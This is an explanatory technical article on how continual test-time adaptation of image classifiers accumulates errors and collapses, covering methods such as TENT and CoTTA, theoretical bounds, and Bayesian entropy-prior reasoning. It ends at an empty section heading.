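# Error accumulation in continual test-time adaptation, and Bayesian methods for limiting it

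## Adapting a deployed model without labels

Test-time adaptation (TTA) means updating a trained model on the unlabelled inputs it meets in use. Engineers normally train a model on labelled examples and freeze its weights (the adjustable numbers inside the network) before deploying it, but under TTA the weights keep changing. Without labels, the training signal has to come from the inputs and the model's own predictions. In *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence*, Niu, Chen and colleagues (2026) place TTA within test-time learning, where a system changes its stored state. They distinguish this from test-time scaling, where a system uses more computation on a query but typically keeps no lasting change.

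A vehicle's camera sends images to a classifier trained on clear daytime pictures. At dusk, low light adds noise to the images. Fog comes in, and later the vehicle speeds up and the images blur. Accuracy drops because the images no longer resemble the training pictures. In *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision*, Maharana, Mishra and colleagues (2026) classify this as covariate shift, in which the inputs change while the relation between an input and its correct label stays the same.

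*Continual Test-Time Domain Adaptation* (Wang, Fink and colleagues, 2022) introduced the protocol for such a stream, continual test-time adaptation (CTTA). The model starts from its source weights $\theta_0$, learned from labelled data. At step $t$ a batch of images $x_t$ arrives, and the model outputs predictions $f_{\theta_t}(x_t)$, which count towards its score. It then uses $x_t$ to update its weights from $\theta_t$ to $\theta_{t+1}$ before the next batch arrives. The model never receives labels for $x_t$ and has no access to the original training data, and nothing in the stream marks when the conditions change, for example from noise to fog. Maharana and colleagues add that compute is often limited to one forward and one backward pass per batch, and that the strict definition allows no reset to the source weights. Several methods relax that last condition.

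### The basic updates

The mildest update leaves every trained weight alone. Many image networks contain batch-normalization layers, which standardize each channel of the internal features $g$ and then stretch and shift the result:

$$\hat g = \gamma\,\frac{g-\mu}{\sigma} + \beta .$$

During training the network stores a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$ for each channel. In fog the features have a different mean and spread, so the stored values are wrong. The remedy is to recompute $\mu$ and $\sigma$ from the current batch, or to blend the new values into a running average, $\mu \leftarrow (1-\lambda)\mu + \lambda\mu_t$. Recomputing them for every batch carries nothing forward, so a mistake on one batch cannot affect the next. But the estimates are noisy when batches are small, and skewed when one kind of object fills the batch, as often happens in consecutive frames from a car.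 Vision transformers, a newer family of image models, normalize within each image, so they have no batch statistics to re-estimate.

Entropy minimization goes a step further and trains some of the weights. The best-known version is TENT, which Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020), in *Tent*, introduced for a single fixed shift. If the model gives class $c$ the probability $p_c$, the entropy of the prediction is

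$$H(p) = -\sum_c p_c \log p_c .$$

The entropy $H$ of a prediction is zero when one class has all the probability and largest when all classes are equally likely. TENT re-estimates the normalization statistics on each batch, then updates the scale $\gamma$ and shift $\beta$ by gradient descent on the entropy. The update for $\gamma$ is $\gamma \leftarrow \gamma - \eta\,\partial H/\partial\gamma$, where $\eta$ is the step size, and $\beta$ is updated the same way. These parameters make up less than 1% of the network, and the rest stay fixed. TENT updates them after predicting on the current batch, so the change takes effect from the next batch.

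Wang and colleagues motivate entropy minimization with the finding that, on corrupted images, predictions with lower entropy had lower error rates. This correlation across many images doesn't guarantee that any one confident prediction is correct. They also point out that the objective has a trivial solution on a single image, which is to assign all the probability to the most likely class. TENT guards against this by optimizing shared parameters over a whole batch, but only partly, because a network that gives every image the same label with full confidence also has zero entropy. Confidence is also a poor guide when the starting predictions are mostly wrong. When a model trained on handwritten digits was applied to photographed house numbers, TENT raised the error from 71.3% to 79.8%.

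A pseudo-label is a model's own prediction used as a training target. The simplest scheme takes the model's top class, $\hat y = \arg\max_c p_c$, and trains the model to minimize the loss $-\log p_{\hat y}$ as if $\hat y$ were the true label, usually only on inputs where the model's confidence passes a threshold. Entropy minimization is similar but uses the model's full set of probabilities as the target instead of the top class. Both methods push the model toward greater confidence in the predictions it already favors.

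CoTTA, the method that came with the CTTA protocol, separates the network that learns from the network that supplies the targets. Two copies of the source model start out identical. The student, with weights $\theta$, trains by gradient descent to match the targets $y'$ of the teacher, with weights $\theta'$:

$$\mathcal L = -\sum_c y'_c \log \hat y_c , \qquad \theta'_{t+1} = \alpha\,\theta'_t + (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{t+1}.$$

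Here $\hat y$ is the student's prediction. The second formula makes the teacher a slow moving average of the student. With $\alpha = 0.99$, for example, the teacher moves 1% of the way towards the student at each step, so one bad batch hardly shifts the targets. The teacher's prediction is also used as the final output.

For difficult images CoTTA averages once more. It makes $N$ randomly altered copies of the image (jittered colours, small rotations, blur, added noise) and uses the teacher's mean prediction over them as the target,

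$$\tilde y' = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=0}^{N-1} f_{\theta'_t}(\mathrm{aug}_i(x_t)),$$

with $N = 32$ in the CIFAR experiments. The averaging switches on only when the untouched source model has low confidence in the image, which stands in for a large shift. Wang and colleagues added the condition because random alterations sometimes made matters worse on images the source model handled confidently. A source model can of course be confidently wrong in fog, and then the switch stays off when it is most needed.

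The last part of CoTTA is random restoration. After each student update, every trainable weight has a small probability $p$ of going back to its source value:

$$M \sim \mathrm{Bernoulli}(p), \qquad W \leftarrow M \odot W_0 + (1-M)\odot W .$$

$M$ is a mask of zeros and ones, $\odot$ multiplies element by element, and $p$ was 0.01. With the common batch size of 200, a corruption covering 10,000 images lasts 50 updates, so about 40% of the weights ($1 - 0.99^{50} \approx 0.4$) return to their source values at least once before the corruption changes. This gradual reset lets CoTTA train the whole network, whereas TENT trains only the normalization layers. In an ablation that removed restoration but kept the averaged targets, the error still rose gradually later in the stream.

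### How a wrong prediction feeds the next one

A toy classifier is enough to show the loop. Let it separate trucks from cars by a single score $s$, with the probability of "truck" equal to $1/(1+e^{-s})$, so that a positive score means "truck". One adjustable shift $b$, starting at zero, is added to every score. For this model a gradient step on the entropy changes $b$ by

$$\Delta b = \eta \sum_i s_i\, p_i (1-p_i),$$

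which means that each image pushes $b$ towards the class that already leads on that image. Suppose every foggy batch holds two trucks and two cars with the unadapted scores in the table below, and let $\eta = 1$. Fog makes car C look slightly like a truck.

| Image | Before adaptation | After 1 update | After 2 updates | After 3 updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truck A | 2.00 | 2.31 | 2.72 | 3.23 |
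| Truck B | 1.00 | 1.31 | 1.72 | 2.23 |
| Car C | 0.40 | 0.71 | 1.12 | 1.63 |
| Car D | −1.00 | −0.69 | −0.28 | 0.23 |
| Share wrong | 25% | 25% | 25% | 50% |

In the first update, A and B raise $b$ by 0.21 and 0.20, the misread car C adds 0.10, and D subtracts 0.20, for a net step of 0.31. That step raises C's wrong score and weakens D's correct one, so in the next batch C adds more and D subtracts less. The step grows to 0.41, then to 0.52. The error rate doesn't change during the first two updates, even though the weights are already getting worse. After the third, the model calls everything a truck. Without adaptation, it would have kept getting three images in four right. The step size is exaggerated, and a real network spreads such changes over thousands of parameters, but the mechanism is the same.

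Error accumulation is the growth of error over a stream because wrong predictions shape later updates. Detecting it requires comparing the adapting model with another model on the same images, either the frozen source model or one that restarts from the source weights, because a rising error curve alone could also mean that the images became harder, for example because fog thickened. Wang and colleagues ran TENT once without interruption and once with a reset to the source weights at each new corruption. These resets require knowing when the corruption changes, and that information would not be available in deployment.

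Collapse is the end state, in which the adapted model assigns most inputs to a few classes. *Controlling Temporal Pseudo-Label Marginals for Stable Online Test-Time Adaptation* (Amar and Lindenbaum, 2026) describes how small biases concentrate the training signal on fewer classes, even in a roughly balanced stream, which then strengthens the biases. Amar and Lindenbaum call a gradual build-up of errors "drift" and a rapid one "collapse". Errors can also accumulate without collapse if the mistakes stay spread over many classes.

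Forgetting is a loss of accuracy on the source distribution caused by adaptation. In the toy case, a clear picture of a car arrives after the fog lifts. The source model would have scored it at −1.00, but the adapted model scores it at 0.23 and classifies it as a truck. Here forgetting and error accumulation occurred together, but a model could also adapt to fog with few errors and still do badly on later clear images. Detecting forgetting therefore requires testing the adapted model on clean images.

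Amar and Lindenbaum tested an ordinary student-teacher learner on a stream of corrupted images in which 50 of 1,000 classes supplied about 84% of the images, and the favoured classes changed over time. With slow updates, the learner averaged 47.5% error on the stream and 17.4% on clean images afterwards. With fast updates, the figures were 86.8% and 76.4%, and the learner collapsed in two of three runs. Three runs is a small sample, and the clean error varied enormously between them, but the gap suggests that the speed of adaptation matters a great deal when a model learns from its own predictions, and a slow moving average does not by itself control which classes receive the pseudo-labels.

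### Bayesian terms

An ordinary network stores one number per weight and no record of how firmly the data fixed that number. Bayesian methods store a probability distribution instead. The weight prior $p(\theta)$ is the distribution held before an update. The likelihood $p(D\mid\theta)$ is the probability that a network with weights $\theta$ gives to the observed data $D$; for labelled images it is the product of $p(y_i \mid x_i,\theta)$ over the examples. Bayes' rule combines the two into the posterior, the distribution held after the update:

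$$p(\theta\mid D) = \frac{p(D\mid\theta)\,p(\theta)}{p(D)} .$$

Weights that were plausible beforehand and predict the data well have the highest posterior probability. An unlabelled stream has no $y_i$, so a Bayesian method for CTTA has to replace the likelihood with something else.

A Bayesian neural network (BNN) has a probability distribution over its weights. To classify an image, it averages the predictions of many weight settings, $p(y\mid x, D) = \int p(y\mid x,\theta)\,p(\theta\mid D)\,d\theta$, in practice using a handful of random draws. If the draws disagree, the averaged probabilities are less extreme. This is appealing for test-time adaptation because a less confident prediction is a gentler training target.

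The difficulty is $p(D)$, an integral over every possible setting of millions of weights. Variational inference avoids it by searching a simple family of distributions for the member $q(\theta)$ closest to the true posterior. The usual family gives each weight an independent Gaussian with its own mean and variance, which doubles the count of stored numbers. The measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

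$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p) = \mathbb E_{\theta\sim q}\big[\log q(\theta) - \log p(\theta)\big],$$

which is zero when the two distributions are equal and positive otherwise. It is not symmetric, so the order of $q$ and $p$ matters. Since nobody can evaluate the posterior directly, the algorithm maximizes the evidence lower bound (ELBO):

$$\mathrm{ELBO}(q) = \mathbb E_{\theta\sim q}\big[\log p(D\mid\theta)\big] - \mathrm{KL}\big(q(\theta)\,\|\,p(\theta)\big).$$

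The first term favors weights that explain the data, and the second penalizes moving away from the prior. The name comes from the identity $\log p(D) = \mathrm{ELBO}(q) + \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p(\theta\mid D))$. The left side does not depend on $q$, so raising the ELBO lowers the KL divergence to the posterior by the same amount.

The penalty in the second term is easy to calculate for the toy classifier. Give the shift $b$ a Gaussian prior centred on 0 with standard deviation 0.5, and suppose that updates move the centre without changing the spread. The KL divergence is then the squared distance moved, divided by $2\times 0.5^2$. Moving from 0 to 1.23, the value of $b$ after three updates, gives a penalty of about 3.0. In standard Bayesian inference on a stream, however, each update uses the previous posterior as its prior, so the third update is penalised only for its own step of 0.52, which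 gives about 0.5. This chaining is sound with true labels, because each posterior summarises real evidence, but wrong pseudo-labels shift the centre from which the next penalty is measured. This is called prior drift, where the weight prior becomes unreliable because it comes from earlier updates on wrong pseudo-labels.

In many TTA papers, "prior" means the class prior $p(y)$, the frequency of each class in the stream, rather than a prior over the weights. For example, Amar and Lindenbaum balance recent pseudo-labels towards a "target prior", which is a list of class frequencies, uniform unless the user specifies otherwise. In the toy stream, the class prior is half trucks and half cars, while the weight prior is a distribution over $b$. Label shift is a change in the class frequencies, whereas prior drift concerns the weights and can happen while the class frequencies stay constant.

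The terminology has also changed. The first version of the abstract of VCoTTA, a variational method for CTTA, used the term "prior drift", and the second uses "error accumulation". The terms are best kept separate, because error accumulation is an effect that can be measured in the predictions if labels are available, while prior drift is a proposed explanation of what goes wrong in the weights to cause it.

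### Test streams and scores

Nearly all the image experiments use the same few test sets. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, built ImageNet-C by applying 15 artificial corruptions to the validation pictures of ImageNet, a collection with 1,000 classes. The corruptions fall into four groups:

- noise: Gaussian, shot and impulse noise
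- blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom
- weather: snow, frost, fog and brightness
- digital: contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression

Each corruption has five severity levels, which makes 75 combinations. Many resemble effects in real photographs, such as Gaussian noise in low light or motion blur from fast movement, but all are generated by algorithms, including the fog. CIFAR10-C and CIFAR100-C apply the same corruptions to small images in 10 and 100 classes.

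In the standard CTTA stream, the model receives images with the 15 corruptions one after another at severity 5, with an abrupt switch between them. Each corruption lasts for 10,000 images on the CIFAR sets and 5,000 on ImageNet-C. A CIFAR stream therefore has 150,000 images, made by applying each corruption to the same 10,000 photographs. A gradual variant raises the severity from 1 to 5 and lowers it again before the corruption changes. Maharana and colleagues value the standard stream because it is controlled and reproducible, but concede that most deployments lack its clean boundaries and equal durations. Hendrycks and Dietterich asked researchers not to train on the corrupted images, because they wanted to measure robustness to corruptions a network had never seen. TTA trains on those images, without their labels, so its error rates measure how well a model adapts and are not comparable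 with robustness scores in the original sense.

The error rate ignores how confident a model was. Two other scores take that into account, and both need the true labels $y_i$, which the experimenter has and the model does not. Over $n$ images, the negative log-likelihood (NLL) and the Brier score are

$$\mathrm{NLL} = -\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \log p(y_i\mid x_i), \qquad \mathrm{Brier} = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\sum_c \big(p(c\mid x_i) - \mathbb 1[c=y_i]\big)^2 ,$$

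where $\mathbb 1[c=y_i]$ is 1 for the true class and 0 for the others. Lower is better for both, and on average a model does best by reporting the true probabilities. They depend on accuracy as well as on calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, so a model can improve its score simply by getting more images right.

The toy model misclassified car C with 60% confidence before adaptation and with 84% after three updates. C counts as one mistake in the error rate both times, but its contribution to the NLL rises from 0.91 to 1.81 and its Brier score from 0.72 to 1.40. The Brier score of a single image cannot exceed 2, whereas the NLL has no upper limit, so a few extremely confident mistakes can dominate its average over a whole stream.

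## Mathematical accounts of how errors compound

Three updates ruined the toy classifier, but only with scores and a step size chosen to suit the demonstration. In general, how fast errors grow depends on how far the inputs shift between updates and how the model uses its pseudo-labels. The oldest theory on this question covers a simpler setting than a CTTA stream, in which a classifier receives a sequence of slightly shifted datasets and trains fully on each one before the next arrives.

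### Errors that multiply

Kumar, Ma and Liang (2020), in *Understanding Self-Training for Gradual Domain Adaptation*, analysed this setting for two classes. The learner has labels only at stage 0. At each later stage it gives every input a hard pseudo-label (the predicted class, without its probability) and trains a new classifier on the result. Their guarantee rests on these assumptions:

- The classifier is linear, and its weight vector has length at most $R$. Such a classifier tries to keep inputs at a distance of at least $1/R$ from its decision boundary, which is called the margin.
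- At every stage, some classifier of this kind has a loss of at most $\alpha^*$.
- Within each class, inputs move by at most $\rho$ from one stage to the next, and $\rho < 1/R$.
- Class frequencies stay constant, and the inputs are not too large on average.

The loss is the ramp loss, which is 1 for a misclassified input, 0 for a correct one beyond the margin, and in between for a correct one inside it. It is therefore never smaller than the error rate. If $L_t$ is the loss at stage $t$ and each stage supplies $n$ unlabelled inputs, then with high probability

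$$L_{t+1} \le \frac{2}{1-\rho R}\,L_t + \alpha^* + O\!\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt n}\right).$$

The denominator comes from the margin. If the old classifier gets an input wrong after the input moves by at most $\rho$, that input already had a ramp loss of at least $1-\rho R$ before the move. So the share of wrong pseudo-labels is at most $L_t/(1-\rho R)$. The factor 2 appears because wrong pseudo-labels both raise the best classifier's training loss, which lets training select a worse one, and make the selected classifier's training loss lower than its true loss.

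Applying the inequality $T$ times gives a bound that grows exponentially in $T$. Even for tiny shifts the factor is about 2, so a loss of 1% can become 32% after five steps. If the inputs move by half the margin, the factor is 4, and the bound passes 100% at the fourth step and no longer limits the loss.

Kumar and colleagues also constructed sequences on which the loss grows exponentially, even with unlimited unlabelled data, so the pessimistic bound is not simply the product of a crude proof. After $2k$ shifts the loss is at least $\tfrac12 2^k$ times its initial value, until it reaches 50%. A loss that starts at 1% is therefore at least 16% after ten shifts. If the inputs don't shift, the loss grows at most linearly, and a loss of 1% rises to no more than 6% after five rounds. Even then, one round of self-training can double the loss, whereas a frozen classifier's loss would not change.

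Self-training can also remove errors when each class is a spherical Gaussian cloud and the two means lie on opposite sides of the origin, moving slowly compared with their distance from it. If the first classifier is close to the best one, each update recovers the best classifier for the new stage exactly, given unlimited data. The clouds leave a sparse region between them, and unlabelled inputs are enough to locate it. Each update has to stay near the previous weights because the training objective has bad minima further away. This restriction resembles a weight prior centred on the last solution. Kumar and colleagues assume that each update finds the right minimum and leave open whether self-training actually does.

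Their experiments with small neural networks came out closer to the favourable case. On handwritten digits that rotated gradually from upright to 60 degrees, a frozen network classified 31.9% of the final images correctly. Self-training directly on the final images gave 33.0%, and self-training through the intermediate angles gave 87.9%. In a separate comparison, removing regularization lowered accuracy from 83.8% to 45.8%, and replacing hard labels with soft ones lowered it to 44.1%. The theory explains both drops. An unregularized classifier can fit its own pseudo-labels better just by scaling up its weights, without changing any prediction, and a soft label equal to the model's own output leaves no error to correct.

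### Errors that add up

Wang, Li and Zhao (2022), in *Understanding Gradual Domain Adaptation*, replaced the multiplication with addition. They require that the classifier's output changes by at most $R$ times the distance an input moves, and that the loss changes by at most $\kappa$ times a change in the output or the label. Inputs lie within a ball of radius 1, and the family of classifiers has limited complexity. For any one classifier $h$, the expected losses $\varepsilon_\mu(h)$ and $\varepsilon_\nu(h)$ under two distributions then satisfy

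$$|\varepsilon_\mu(h)-\varepsilon_\nu(h)| \le \kappa\sqrt{R^2+1}\;W_p(\mu,\nu),$$

where $W_p$ is the Wasserstein distance, a measure of how far probability mass has to travel to turn one distribution into the other. With $\Delta$ as the average distance between consecutive stages, they obtain

$$\varepsilon_T(h_T) \le \varepsilon_0(h_0) + O\!\left(T\Delta + \frac{T}{\sqrt n}\right) + \tilde O\!\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{nT}}\right).$$

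In the newer analysis, the initial error enters the bound once, and each stage adds to it. This analysis also makes weaker assumptions. The older one depends on the ramp loss and on the largest distance any input moves, so a few outliers can make its bound uninformative. The newer one works with many loss functions, uses the average distance, and doesn't require shifts to be smaller than the margin.

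Suppose $\kappa=1$, $R=10$ and each shift is 0.001, a hundredth of the margin. Ignoring sampling error, each stage adds about one percentage point to the additive bound, so it rises from 1% to 6% after five stages. The older bound gives 34% for the same shifts. For shifts close to the margin the comparison reverses, because a single stage then adds more than 1, the maximum ramp loss, to the additive bound. If the classes are perfectly separable and data are unlimited, the older theorem still guarantees zero loss at every stage.

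The additive result also does not account for an example from Kumar and colleagues. With no shift and unlimited data, the result allows no increase in loss, but in the example the loss doubles under those conditions. The likely reason is the form of the pseudo-labels. In Wang and colleagues' equations, the new classifier is fitted to the old one's numerical outputs, which the old one already fits perfectly. Wang and colleagues describe hard labels as a small modification of the loss, but the doubling example suggests that the modification matters.

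A second weakness is that the inequality for one classifier $h$ also applies to the frozen source model. Chaining it over the stages gives $\varepsilon_T(h_0)\le\varepsilon_0(h_0)+\kappa\sqrt{R^2+1}\,T\Delta$, with no sampling-error term. The additive bound therefore limits how much harm adaptation can do, but it can't show that adapting the model is better than leaving it alone.

The term $T/\sqrt n$ leads to the testable prediction that splitting a large shift into more stages helps at first, until the estimation error from each stage outweighs the benefit. Wang and colleagues found this pattern on all four of their datasets. *Gradual Domain Adaptation* (2023) gives the same bound and recommends constructing intermediate stages along the shortest path from source to target. This advice is useful for assembling training data, but it can't be applied to a camera in traffic, where the sequence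 of shifts is outside anyone's control.

### A two-class model of collapse

Hoang, Vo and Do (2023), in *Persistent Test-time Adaptation in Recurring Testing Scenarios*, wanted to know how a model ends up ignoring whole classes. They studied a classifier simple enough to solve on paper. Each input is a single number from one of two Gaussian classes with means $\mu_0$ and $\mu_1$. The classifier stores an estimated mean and variance for each class, starts with the correct values, and assigns each input to the class that makes it more likely. It then moves the estimate for class $y$ towards the average of the inputs that received pseudo-label $y$:

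$$\hat\mu_{y,t} = (1-\alpha)\,\hat\mu_{y,t-1} + \alpha\,\mathbb E[X_t \mid \hat Y_t = y].$$

Here $\alpha$ is the weight on the new data, so a larger value means faster adaptation, the reverse of its role in CoTTA's formula. Hoang and colleagues then inject errors by switching some correct class-1 labels to class 0. The error rate they track is

$$\epsilon_t = \Pr(Y_t = 1 \mid \hat Y_t = 0),$$

the share of class-0 pseudo-labels that are wrong. They call it the false negative rate, although that term usually means the share of class-1 inputs that receive label 0.

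They define collapse as follows. A model has collapsed from step $\tau$ if there is a set of classes $\tilde{\mathcal Y}$ that still occurs in the stream, $\Pr(Y_t\in\tilde{\mathcal Y})>0$, while the model stops predicting it:

$$\lim_{t\to\tau}\Pr(\hat Y_t\in\tilde{\mathcal Y}) = 0 .$$

This definition is broader than one that requires most inputs to end up in a few classes, because losing one class out of a thousand would count. With two classes, the definitions agree.

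The analysis allows errors in only one direction, so every class-0 input is labeled correctly. If class 0 has frequency $p_0$, its share of the predictions is $p_0/(1-\epsilon_t)$. Collapse happens exactly when $\epsilon_t$ reaches $p_1$, the frequency of class 1. The table uses the values from the simulation, $\mu_0=0$, $\mu_1=2$ and equal class frequencies, and shows where the class-0 estimate would settle if $\epsilon$ stayed constant.

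| Wrong share of class-0 labels, $\epsilon$ | Predictions of class 0 | Estimated mean of class 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0 |
| 0.1 | 56% | 0.2 |
| 0.3 | 71% | 0.6 |
| 0.5 | 100% | 1.0 |

In the last row the class-0 cluster covers all the data, and its variance has doubled from 1 to 2. Their main theorem describes the way there. Let $d_t$ be the distance between the expected class-0 estimate and $\mu_1$. Then

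$$d_t - d_{t-1} \le \alpha\, p_0\left(|\mu_0-\mu_1| - \frac{d_{t-1}}{1-\epsilon_t}\right).$$

The estimate moves towards the other class whenever $\epsilon_t > 1 - d_{t-1}/|\mu_0-\mu_1|$. The right-hand side is zero at the start, so any wrong labels will move the estimate.

This inequality isn't sufficient for collapse, however long it holds, although Hoang and colleagues present its holding for long enough as a condition for collapse. A constant rate of 0.3 satisfies it at every step, yet the estimate never passes 0.6 and 29% of predictions still go to class 1. For collapse, $\epsilon_t$ also has to keep rising. The theorem doesn't derive that rise from the update, so the evidence for this part of the loop comes from the simulation. The researchers gave the classifier 6,000 inputs in batches of 10, with $\alpha=0.05$, and flipped 10% of the correct class-1 labels at each step. The error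 rate climbed until the two clusters merged. Without the flips, the classifier stayed accurate.

According to the theorem, collapse is faster when the algorithm has a large $\alpha$ or a high $\epsilon_t$, and when the data have a high $p_0$ or a small distance between the classes. The distance matters indirectly, because a classifier confuses close classes more often, which raises $\epsilon_t$. The distance itself cancels out of the inequality if $d_t$ is measured as a fraction of $|\mu_0-\mu_1|$. Image networks show the same tendency. A collapsed model on CIFAR10-C labelled almost every animal "deer" and vehicles "airplane", and the classes most likely to merge were those that the source model represented as similar. Hoang and colleagues used the analysis to design PeTTA, a method that adapts more cautiously as its features move away from the source.

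### Why entropy minimization favours the leading class

In the Gaussian model the wrong labels come from outside. Entropy minimization can produce a similar imbalance without any injected errors, as Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SaTeen*, show from its gradient. Let $u_i$ be the logit of class $i$, the score that the network turns into the probability $p_i$. The entropy splits into two parts,

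$$H = -\sum_i p_i u_i + \log\sum_i e^{u_i}.$$

Minimizing the first part rewards high scores on probable classes, while the second part holds all the scores down. Differentiating gives

$$-\frac{\partial H}{\partial u_i} = p_i\,(u_i-\bar u), \qquad \bar u = \sum_j p_j u_j .$$

A descent step raises each logit that is above the weighted average $\bar u$ and lowers each logit that is below it. The leading class's logit is always above the average. For probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the three logits move in proportion to +0.17, −0.05 and −0.12. The formula does not depend on which class is correct.

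This is harmless as long as different images pull towards different classes. Trouble starts when one class leads on too many of them. Liu and colleagues measure the imbalance as $\delta$, the share of predictions that go to the most frequently predicted class. Suppose that each image in this group pushes the shared weights towards that class with an average strength of at least $m$, and that no image pushes in any direction with a strength above $M$. The average update then favours the dominant class whenever

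$$\delta > \frac{M}{M+m}.$$

Since $m$ can't exceed $M$, the threshold is at least one half. It assumes the worst case, in which the remaining images all push the opposite way at full strength. This rarely happens, so collapse can begin from a milder imbalance. The proof also assumes that one direction in weight space raises the dominant class for all images, and nobody has measured $m$ and $M$ in a real network. The published theorem contains a sign error. It gives the gradient a positive component along this direction, but by the paper's own derivative, the descent step's component is positive and the gradient's is negative.

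Their remedy follows from the same formula. They cut a copy of the image into patches, shuffle them, and reduce the reward for any class that the network still predicts on the shuffled copy, since such a prediction can't depend much on the object's shape.

### Shrinking use of the classes

The share of the top class is a crude measure when there are 1,000 classes. Amar and Lindenbaum track the whole distribution of recent pseudo-labels instead. They average the predicted probabilities over a window to get $\bar p$ and calculate the effective number of classes,

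$$C_{\text{eff}} = \exp\Big(-\sum_c \bar p_c\log\bar p_c\Big).$$

The effective number of classes, $C_{\text{eff}}$, equals 1,000 if a model uses 1,000 classes equally and 1 if it uses only one. On a balanced ImageNet-C stream, $C_{\text{eff}}$ fell gradually and error drifted up late in the stream. Both changes were stronger when a few classes dominated. When the skew changed and updates were fast, $C_{\text{eff}}$ dropped sharply as the model collapsed. Although $C_{\text{eff}}$ fell as error rose, this doesn't establish that the fall comes first or causes the errors.

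An intervention called SCALAR, proposed by Amar and Lindenbaum, gives better evidence. It keeps the last 1,024 predictions in a queue and rescales them until every class has roughly the same total probability. The rescaled predictions for the current batch provide half of the training signal. On the skewed stream where the ordinary student-teacher learner had collapsed under fast updates, SCALAR prevented collapse in all three runs and cut the average error from 86.8% to 48.1% and the NLL from 13.37 to 2.15. The collapsed learner's NLL was worse than the 6.9 that a uniform guess over 1,000 classes would score. SCALAR also stopped collapse in EATA, which already filters its training images for confidence and diversity. With a high learning rate, EATA collapsed in four of eight runs without SCALAR and in none with it.

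A low $C_{\text{eff}}$ can be correct, however. In the stream dominated by 50 classes, even a perfect classifier would have a value of only about 124, so forcing equal class use conflicts with the true class frequencies. With slow updates, SCALAR raised the error on this stream from 47.5% to 49.1%. Amar and Lindenbaum also removed the other 950 classes and ran the stream five times. On the last pass, cautious EATA's error fell to 44.2% without balancing, 48.7% with uniform balancing, and 42.6% with the true class frequencies as the target. These last figures average only two runs, and a deployed system would not know the true frequencies.

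### Outside the assumptions

Neither self-training bound can predict the error on a standard CTTA stream. A CIFAR stream with batches of 200 has 750 updates, so $T/\sqrt n$ alone is about 53, although the loss cannot exceed 1. If each corruption counts as one stage of 10,000 images, that term falls to 0.15, but every stage then begins with an abrupt change, which violates the assumption of small shifts. CTTA methods also take one small gradient step per batch, whereas the bounds apply to a learner that trains to the optimum at each stage.

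The kind of gradual change also matters. Kumar and colleagues repeated the digit experiment with a stream that mixed upright images with a growing share of images rotated by about 60 degrees. The proportions changed only slightly between stages, yet self-training through them reached just 33.5% accuracy, no better than adapting directly to the final stage. By the same reasoning, a stream in which foggy frames slowly become more common is not gradual in the sense the theory needs.

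None of these models includes batch normalization, whose statistics become skewed when one class fills a batch. But collapse can happen without it. Liu and colleagues ran TENT on ImageNet-C with a network that normalizes each image separately. The adapted network averaged 8.2% accuracy over the continual stream, compared with 30.6% for the frozen network.

The Gaussian model's most serious omission is deep features. Its inputs stay fixed while the classifier's estimates change, and the surviving cluster widens until it covers everything. In a deep network, adaptation changes the features too. When Liu and colleagues followed a collapse on foggy images, the features of the images assigned to the dominant class bunched together, with a variance well below that of the same class in the source model. The Gaussian model correctly describes how predictions concentrate in one class, but its cluster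 widens where the observed features contracted, so a monitor that looked for a widening cluster would miss this collapse.

The entropy gradient has the same form for any softmax classifier, whatever its layers, but it is exact only for the image that produced it. The step's effect on other images depends on the features they share with that image, and no theorem here covers that effect for a deep network. The doubling examples of Kumar and colleagues show that more unlabelled data cannot by itself make self-training safe, even for a linear classifier that starts with a small error. Any guarantee for a richer model would need further assumptions to rule such cases out.

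## How Bayesian inference learns from unlabelled inputs

Bayes' rule needs an extra assumption before it can use an unlabelled stream at all. A classifier describes labels given inputs, $p(y\mid x,\theta)$, and makes no claim about which inputs will arrive. Let a separate set of parameters $\phi$ describe the inputs, with a prior independent of the prior on the weights $\theta$. After the labelled examples in $D$ and one unlabelled input $\tilde x$, the joint posterior is

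$$p(\theta,\phi\mid D,\tilde x)\;\propto\;\Big[p(\theta)\prod_i p(y_i\mid x_i,\theta)\Big]\Big[p(\phi)\,p(\tilde x\mid\phi)\prod_i p(x_i\mid\phi)\Big].$$

The new input appears only in the bracket with $\phi$, so the posterior over the weights does not change. In the toy classifier, a foggy picture without a label contributes the probability of "truck" plus the probability of "car", which is 1 for every value of the shift $b$. Ten thousand such pictures also contribute 1, so they leave the posterior over $b$ unchanged. Grandvalet and Bengio (2004) write in *Semi-supervised Learning by Entropy Minimization* that "unlabeled data convey no information" in this standard setting.

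### The entropy prior

Grandvalet and Bengio supply the missing link by assuming that the classes are well separated, so that most inputs have one clear label. Their measure of separation is the conditional entropy $H(\theta)$, the expected value over the inputs of the entropy that TENT minimizes. The prior belief is that $H(\theta)$ has a small expected value $h$. Many priors satisfy this, and Grandvalet and Bengio choose the one that commits to as little as possible beyond it, by maximizing the prior's own entropy, $-\int p\log p\,d\theta$. With a multiplier $\nu$ for the constraint that $p$ integrates to 1 and a multiplier $\lambda$ for the constraint on $H$, the maximum satisfies

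$$-\log p(\theta) - 1 - \nu - \lambda H(\theta) = 0, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p(\theta)\propto e^{-\lambda H(\theta)} .$$

Given an ordinary prior $\mu(\theta)$, the distribution closest to it in KL divergence under the same constraint is proportional to $\mu(\theta)\,e^{-\lambda H(\theta)}$. This reduces the prior probability of weights that make the inputs look ambiguous, and a larger $\lambda$ reduces it more sharply.

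Calculating $H(\theta)$ exactly would require a model of the inputs. Grandvalet and Bengio instead replace the expectation with an average over the available inputs, which is how unlabelled images enter the posterior. This average is accurate only if the classifier's output changes smoothly between data points, so they also penalize abrupt changes.

The most probable weights then maximize $\log p(D\mid\theta)+\log\mu(\theta)-\lambda H(\theta)$. Without the terms for the labelled data and the ordinary prior, only TENT's objective remains. TENT has trivial solutions because nothing else in its objective counteracts the entropy term, which favours confident predictions.

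### When the assumption is false

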